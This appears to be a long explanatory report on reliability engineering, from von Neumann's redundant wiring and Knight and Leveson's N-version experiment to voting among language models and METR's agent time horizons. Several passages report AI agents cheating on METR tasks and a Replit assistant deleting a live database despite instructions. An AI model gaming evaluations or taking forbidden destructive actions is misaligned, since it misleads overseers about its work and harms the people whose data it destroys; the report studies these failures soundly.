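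Engineers in the early 1960s disagreed about how much to rely on redundancy. *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961), by engineers at Bell, warned that improving every block of a complex system could be uneconomical, and offered redundancy as the alternative. Lyons (1962), in IBM's journal, saw redundancy as a supplement to reliable parts and simple designs, not a replacement for them. For a particular case, the formula shows which is cheaper. If ordinary parts fail 1% of the time, a better part is the cheaper choice when it fails no more than 0.03% of the time and costs less than three ordinary parts and a voter.

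Some arrangements need no voter. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) analyzes relays, which are electrical switches, that sometimes fail to close and sometimes close when they shouldn't. Two relays in a row guard against wrongly closing, because both have to close before current flows. Two such pairs side by side guard against failing to close, because either pair can carry the current. If each relay makes each kind of mistake 1% of the time, the group of four fails to close 0.04% of the time and wrongly closes 0.02% of the time.

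Where there is a voter, it can fail too. If it reverses the result with probability v, the failure rate becomes

v + (1 − 2v)(3p² − 2p³).

If each copy fails 1% of the time and the voter fails 0.1% of the time, the whole system fails 0.13% of the time, mostly because of the voter. Engineers could use three voters, but then something has to compare their votes. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, likened this to asking who will watch the watchman. Von Neumann's first solution roughly tripled the number of parts for every consecutive step in a calculation, so a calculation of 160 steps would have needed about 10⁷⁶ times as many parts.

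Von Neumann's more practical design replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counted as "on" if at least 93% of its wires carried a signal and as "off" if at most 7% did. The table is for basic parts that err once in 200 operations, and it uses figures that a later editor recalculated from von Neumann's formula.

| Wires per bundle | Chance of a malfunction per operation | Nines |
|---|---|---|
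| 1,000 | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.31% | 2.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.037% | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.5 |
| 20,000 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 18.0 |

In von Neumann's design, each additional nine of reliability takes another 1,000 to 1,200 wires per bundle, however many nines the machine already has. This fits the claim that every nine takes the same amount of work, if work is measured in hardware. But a bundle of 1,000 wires is still less reliable than a single part, so the design needs even more hardware before it improves reliability at all. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000-fold copying to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of his day.

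### Codes need fewer spare parts

A few extra bits can protect many bits of stored data, which takes much less storage than copying the data. Each of these check bits records whether the number of ones in a particular group of bits is odd or even. The groups overlap, so when one bit flips, the combination of checks that fail identifies it.

With r check bits there are 2ʳ possible combinations. One has to mean "no error," and each of the k data bits and r check bits needs its own. The code can therefore correct any single error if

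2ʳ ≥ k + r + 1.

For 64 bits of data, seven check bits are enough, because 2⁷ is 128 and the code needs only 72 combinations. Memory chips in servers commonly store an eighth check bit, which lets the computer detect, but not correct, two wrong bits.

The table compares this code with three full copies, assuming that each bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

| Protection for 64 bits | Extra storage | Chance of an error it can't correct | Nines |
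|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64 in a million | 4.2 |
| Eight check bits | 12.5% | 2.6 in a billion | 8.6 |
| Three copies and a vote on each bit | 200% | 0.19 in a billion | 9.7 |

The code adds 4.4 nines and uses an eighth more storage. Storing three copies instead adds 1.1 more nines than the code does, but uses 16 times as much extra storage.

Error-correcting codes work so well for memory because the correct output is whatever the computer stored. A calculation produces something new, so check bits on its inputs can't show whether the result is right. The arithmetic also holds only if errors are scattered. If one broken chip corrupts many bits of the same word, a code that corrects single errors can't repair it.

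### One cause, several failures

Engineers call a single cause that disables several redundant parts at once a common-cause failure. Suppose a part fails 1% of the time, and 5% of those failures affect every copy. The shared failures alone occur 0.05% of the time, and no vote can remove them. (The 5% is only an illustration, since the true share varies from system to system.)

| Copies | Failures per million, all independent | Failures per million, 5% shared | Nines, 5% shared |
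|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 298 | 769 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 508 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 500 | 3.3 |

Going from three copies to seven adds only 0.2 of a nine here, though it would add almost three nines if failures were independent. In general, if a share s of failures is common to all copies, redundancy can add at most −log₁₀(s) nines. That limit is 1.3 nines when s is 5% and two nines when s is 1%.

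Better parts still improve reliability after extra copies have stopped helping. If each part failed 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, and 5% of failures were still shared, three copies would fail 53 times per million instead of 769. That is a gain of 1.2 nines, compared with two nines if failures were independent, but it is far more than four extra copies would bring.

Duplicate telephone computers had this weakness because both ran the same program. Physical parts can also share a flaw. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions an airplane that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system.

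### Two good engines

Airlines relied on better engines rather than extra ones when they replaced many four-engine planes with twin-engine planes on ocean routes. Regulators had required twin-engine planes to stay fairly close to an airport, but relaxed the limits as engines became more reliable.

A twin can fly on one engine, so the main danger is that the other engine fails before the airplane can land. Suppose each engine shuts down at a rate of λ per hour, the flight lasts H hours, and the nearest airport is up to T hours away. The calculation is the same as for Bell's paired telephone computers, with the flight to the airport in place of the repair. If the failures are independent,

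chance of losing both engines ≈ 2λ²HT.

The chance of a double failure is proportional to the square of the shutdown rate, so engines that are ten times as reliable make it 100 times rarer. The table uses invented rates for an eight-hour flight.

| | Older engines | Newer engines |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdowns per engine | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Longest flight to an airport | 1 hour | 3 hours |
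| Twin-engine flights with a shutdown | 1 in 625 | 1 in 6,250 |
| Twin-engine flights that lose both engines | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 208 million |

In this example the newer airplane can fly three times as far from an airport and still be 33 times less likely to lose both engines. Four of the older engines would also make a total loss of power very unlikely, but an engine would shut down on one flight in 313, and the airline would have to buy and maintain twice as many engines.

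However, contaminated fuel can stop every engine on an airplane, and so can a maintenance mistake that a mechanic repeats on each one. If one in 1,000 shutdowns of the newer engines had such a cause, twin-engine airplanes would lose both engines about 33 times as often from shared causes as from independent ones. Long flights on two engines therefore depend on preventing shared failures as well as building better engines.

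### Programs that fail together

Because every copy of a program has the same bugs, computer scientists in the 1970s proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same job and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats, and a Swedish railway system turned signals red if its two programs' outputs differed.

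In 1986 Knight and Leveson published a test of whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

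Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures had been independent, this would have happened only about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, including programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different people got them wrong in similar ways. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier users had debugged.

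Voting among the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment would still have improved reliability a good deal, although the experiment is often cited as evidence against voting. Their failure counts are enough to calculate how often a vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail.

| | Failures per million inputs | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 | 3.2 |
| Vote among three, actual failures | 37 | 4.4 |
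| Vote among three, if failures were independent | 1.1 | 6.0 |

Voting among the three programs added 1.3 nines of reliability, 1.5 fewer than it would have added if the programs had not shared mistakes. Whether that gain justifies paying for three programs depends on how reliable one team could have made a single program with three times the budget, which the experiment did not test.

AI has since made extra programs very cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents wrote 69 programs from the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed all 200 tests. When those 48 were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer cut the average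 number of failures from 387 to 131, a gain of less than half a nine of reliability.

The agents' programs gained much less from voting than the students' programs did, because their faults overlapped more. Many programs that should have found the smallest circle enclosing three points instead found the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Using different programming languages did little to prevent this overlap. Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had already concluded that minor differences in how people develop programs would do little to reduce shared failures.

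Choosing a better component would have prevented more failures than voting. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ran without a failure, so any one of them was more reliable than the average group of three. But nobody could have identified them from the acceptance tests, because all 48 programs had passed. Voting also limits the damage from a bad choice. The worst program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 times for the worst group of three.

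### Voting among language models

Meyerson and colleagues showed how much redundancy can achieve with language models under good conditions by solving a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered a single move, and the voting rule required a lead of three votes.

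If a model gets one step in 1,000 wrong, roughly the rate in this experiment, it will make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. If errors are independent, requiring a lead of two votes reduces the expected number of mistakes to about one, and a lead of three to 0.001.

Redundancy was clearly cheaper than a better component here. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. They calculated that the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they never made a mistake and needed no votes, because a million calls to them would cost more than several million calls to the small model.

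The savings depend on dividing the work into very small steps. If a model gets 90% of steps right, voting on blocks of ten steps costs about 2.6 times as much per step as voting on each step separately. Voting on blocks of 50 steps costs about 170 times as much, because two attempts at a long block rarely agree on every step.

Even on this puzzle, wrong answers sometimes coincided. Meyerson and colleagues made this rarer by discarding badly formatted or unusually long answers, which were often signs that the model had become confused. They also gave the model the correct strategy in advance, and every move had one right answer that a program could compare exactly, but much real work has neither advantage.

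Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so asking several of them may not solve the problem of shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the independence that voting needs may shrink as models improve.

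*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no benefit from mixing model families. Pairs of related models agreed on 42% of their shared errors and pairs of unrelated models on 44%. In a test of numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated the random scatter in a model's answers from its consistent bias on each question. The scatter was independent between attempts, so averaging many attempts removed it. But the biases of different models were correlated (0.64 to 0.83, depending on the method), so averaging across models left most of the bias in place.

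*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the loss as a number of effective votes. If N voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 votes, and even an unlimited number would count as only 1/ρ, or 3.3. The paper also tried giving each attempt at a competition math problem a different strategy, such as working backward, to make the errors less alike. This did not help, and the accuracy of the underlying model mattered most. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine models from seven families and found that it was worth between 2.0 and 2.5 votes.

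*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error rate that remains however many models vote. Each model's errors depend partly on a factor that affects all of them, such as how misleading a question is, and partly on chance. If the shared factor has a weight of c, between 0 and 1, and each model alone errs with probability e, a vote among unlimited models errs with probability

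Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With c at 0.6, models that err 10% of the time can reach 4.9% at best, a gain of 0.3 of a nine. Models that err 1% of the time can reach 0.13%, a gain of 0.9. As with von Neumann's copies, voting helps good components most.

On some tests, a majority vote among models is less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option could win the vote.

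Voting can still help identify doubtful answers. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six methods for making a model's output more reliable. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not correct wrong ones. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 records and gets 100 wrong. If repeated attempts disagree on 80 of the wrong records and 40 of the right ones, withholding all 120 leaves 880 records, of which 20 are wrong. The error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%, but the number of correct records also falls, from 900 to 860, and someone has to deal with the 120 withheld records.

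This is useful when people can check the doubtful cases, as they do with addresses that mail-sorting machines can't read. It doesn't catch a mistake that appears in every attempt. InfoQ recommends improving the first extraction before adding more checks and, where possible, replacing the model's answer with an ordinary database lookup.

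## What do these histories suggest about AI agents?

By spring 2026 the best AI agent could finish about half of the software tasks that take a person two working days, but it reached 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person about three hours. If the length of the tasks agents can handle keeps doubling every four months or so, they will add a nine (a tenfold cut in failures) on tasks of a fixed length about every one to two years, while airlines took about 30 years per nine. But the estimate for agents comes from tidy tasks that a program can check, and agents seem less reliable and slower to improve on messier work.

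### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a research nonprofit, has published the best-known measurements of time horizons. Its staff time skilled people on each task, run each agent on the task six times, and fit a curve of the agent's success rate against the time people took (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve passes through 50%. The table takes GPT-5's horizons from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the others from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data.

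| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
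| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The longest horizons are very uncertain. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. In an earlier review, METR's staff rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. If 16% of successes are false, an agent with a perfect score is 84% reliable, or 0.8 of a nine.

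In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and some that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they test are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful.

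Agents also do worse on real work than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform for the company's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the models. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

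The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal data with an extrapolation of METR's results, which puts the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the difference may come from requests that were impossible or too vague for any agent to fulfill. If these made up a fifth of all requests, even a perfect agent would not succeed on more than 80%.

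### From hours to nines

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model for converting one horizon into another. Suppose every minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of a mistake that ruins it. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

success rate = 2^(−t/T).

Each additional stretch of length T halves the chance of success. To find the 99% horizon, we set the success rate to 0.99 and solve for t:

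t = T × log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145T,

which is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. (This is the same arithmetic that gave an even chance of finishing 69 steps at 99% reliability per step, with minutes in place of steps.)

The model also predicts how fast agents gain nines. When a task is much shorter than T, the failure rate is close to 0.69t/T, so a tenfold increase in T cuts failures on that task tenfold, which adds one nine. This increase takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, agents gain a nine every 13 to 23 months. METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, which gives 14 months per nine, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 17 months.

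If the risk of failure per minute were constant, as in Ord's model, every agent's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon. The ratios in the table range from 4.3 to 10.3, so agents are less reliable on short tasks than Ord's model predicts from their 50% horizons.

A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The risk per minute might be constant within each task but vary widely between tasks. Easy tasks would then keep the success rate up at long durations, while hard ones would pull it down even at short durations. The IBM faults that Adams studied produced diminishing returns for much the same reason, since they also differed widely in how often they occurred.

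METR's own curve fits this pattern better. It can be written as

failure rate / success rate = (t/T)ᵏ,

where k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The value of k that matches both of Mythos Preview's horizons is 0.80. The table compares what the two formulas imply for that model.

| Reliability | Task length with constant risk | Task length on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 17.4 hours |
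| 80% | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 2.6 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 99% | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.5 minutes | 12 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors in their instructions, no agent could score above 98%. Mistakes in reference transcripts similarly limit how low measured speech recognition error rates can go.

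The time a task takes people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI models at these short lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length. It hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Both estimates of the 99% horizon fall in this 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight change in reliability can change the horizon several-fold.

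The estimated time to gain each nine of reliability is more certain, because it depends on the doubling time and k rather than on the exact horizons. On METR's curve, once failures are rare, gaining a nine on a fixed task takes about 3.3/k doublings of the time horizon.

| Curve | Doublings per nine | Years per nine if horizons double every 129 days | Years per nine if they double every 7 months |
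|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| METR's curve, Mythos Preview | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| METR's curve, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Seven months is close to the trend for 2019–2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in how long the tasks take people affects the trend. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time as well as the horizons, but this has not been tested.

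These calculations assume that k stays the same as models improve. Nguyen and Fithian provide some support for this. They found that a curve with the same steepness for every model predicted unseen results better than METR's original method, which fitted a separate steepness to each. If k does stay the same, agents' horizons at high reliability are growing at about the same rate as their 50% horizons, but aren't catching up.

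Mythos Preview's curve gives it a 91% success rate on one-hour tasks. If agents add a nine every 1.5 years, they would reach 99.9% on such tasks in early 2029 and 99.999% in early 2032, within the decade that Karpathy expected agents to need. But on the same curve, an agent with a 99.999% success rate on one-hour tasks would have an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person about 800 working years. One formula is unlikely to hold over such a range. The forecast also ignores outages of the AI services themselves, which would often cause more failures than a 99.9% success rate allows.

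### Two years of small gains in consistency

Time horizons combine ability and reliability, since an agent can fail because a task is beyond it or because it makes a mistake on one it can usually do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended questions that take several steps to answer, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service.

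They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives a change in conditions, such as a failing tool or a reworded request.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as those against destructive actions, and how much harm follows.

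The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of it because an average could hide rare disasters.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Updated results on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page were similar in late November 2026. Reliability had improved moderately on structured tasks and barely on open-ended ones. Agents handled faulty tools well but could still fail when someone rephrased a request. They had become better at predicting their overall success rate, but not consistently better at predicting which tasks they would fail. To gain nines of reliability by asking for help, as sorting machines and Waymo's cars do, an agent must recognize the cases it can't handle.

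Small gains in these scores don't translate directly into small gains in nines. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its consistency of outcome is

(2p − 1)²,

averaged over all the tasks. This is zero for an agent that succeeds half the time, and one for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64. A nine later it scores 0.96, and the next nine adds less than 0.04. A very reliable agent would therefore show little further progress on this scale.

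But agents are not yet near that point. They have not reached 99% accuracy on these benchmarks, because an agent that accurate would score at least 0.96 for outcome consistency, however its failures were spread among the tasks, and the leaderboard still lists outcome consistency as low. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to attempt a task.

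### Why agents could improve faster than older technologies

When a developer fixes a fault in a model, every copy can receive the fix at once. By contrast, United Airlines' 1974 warning about Dulles airport never reached TWA's crews, and hospitals had to train anesthetists and buy monitors one site at a time.

Trials of agents are also cheap and quick. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations could take about a day if nothing broke. At that rate, the 30,000 trials without a failure needed to demonstrate 99.99% reliability would take a month, and developers can run many more agents in parallel. Testers of flight software can't speed up their trials like this. But the trials have to resemble real work, and running the same 228 tasks thousands of times would reveal little about how an agent performs on other tasks.

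Developers also replace whole models every few months, whereas Airbus's jet generations came 8 to 16 years apart. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its 50% horizon. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too conservative.

In his interview with Karpathy, Patel gave another reason to expect agents to improve faster than self-driving cars did. Self-driving engineers spent much of their time getting cars to perceive the world and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations. Language models already have a good deal of perception and common sense, so moving an agent into a new kind of work might be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city.

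Karpathy was not convinced that today's models save developers so much work, since they are still fallible and have many gaps. But one of his own early projects gives Patel's argument some support. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He told Patel that the project came far too early, because an agent that presses keys almost at random rarely gets a reward to learn from. Developers now build such agents on language models that can already interpret much of what is on the screen.

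Patel's argument is strongest for the early nines. General knowledge can keep an agent from making thousands of elementary mistakes, which is how it gets from a poor demonstration to a good one. The later nines depend on eliminating rare failures, and broad knowledge doesn't help find them. In the same interview, Karpathy listed abilities that agents lacked in 2025, such as remembering what someone has told them. An agent without lasting memory can repeat a mistake the next day that a person might have learned to avoid.

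### Why they could improve more slowly

Many AI agents run on copies of the same model, so a fault can spread as widely as a fix. A bad model update can affect every customer in the same afternoon, whereas a bad pilot endangers one airplane at a time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often they all fail at once. Voting among models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because those models also share many mistakes.

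New models can also bring new faults. Chip makers see defects jump with every generation, and Waymo's disengagement rate became almost four times worse when it began testing a new vehicle. GPT-5.4 had a shorter 80% horizon than GPT-5.2, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability stops being valid whenever the model, its tools or the documents it relies on change. A company that replaces its model every three months may never collect enough evidence to show that any one version is 99.99% reliable, even if each is better than the last.

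Open-ended work is a more basic obstacle. Developers improve models at coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each attempt and rewards success. This is harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to appear, as with choosing a research direction. Defects likewise fell much faster on factory lines than in product development. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. This finding covers only four months, but it is some of the only evidence about progress on real work.

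Agents also have nothing like aviation's accident investigations or the reports nuclear plants send to INPO. Some failures become well known, as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. But Pan and colleagues point out that developers rarely record exposure, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a rise in incidents means that agents became less reliable or that people used them more.

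### The fields that failed are missing

Telephones, airliners, reactors and chips have decades of failure records partly because they became reliable enough for people to keep using them. A technology that stalled at two nines would probably have lost its customers and left little data. If five of ten equally promising technologies stall, and only the other five leave long records, a historian will find steady progress in every record and may conclude that continued work always improves reliability. The histories therefore indicate how long nines take when a field keeps gaining them, but not how likely a new field is to keep gaining them.

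The evidence that includes failures is less encouraging. Anesthesia deaths did not fall in poorer countries, Analog Devices stopped improving after its layoff, and Cruise lost its driverless permits in California.

Selection affects the measurements of agents as well. METR's original tasks had to be self-contained and have answers a program could check, and developers can most easily train models on such tasks. A pace of one nine every one to two years is therefore most plausible for work of that kind, such as fixing a bug that an automatic test can detect. The record for work that nobody can check quickly is still too short to calculate a pace.
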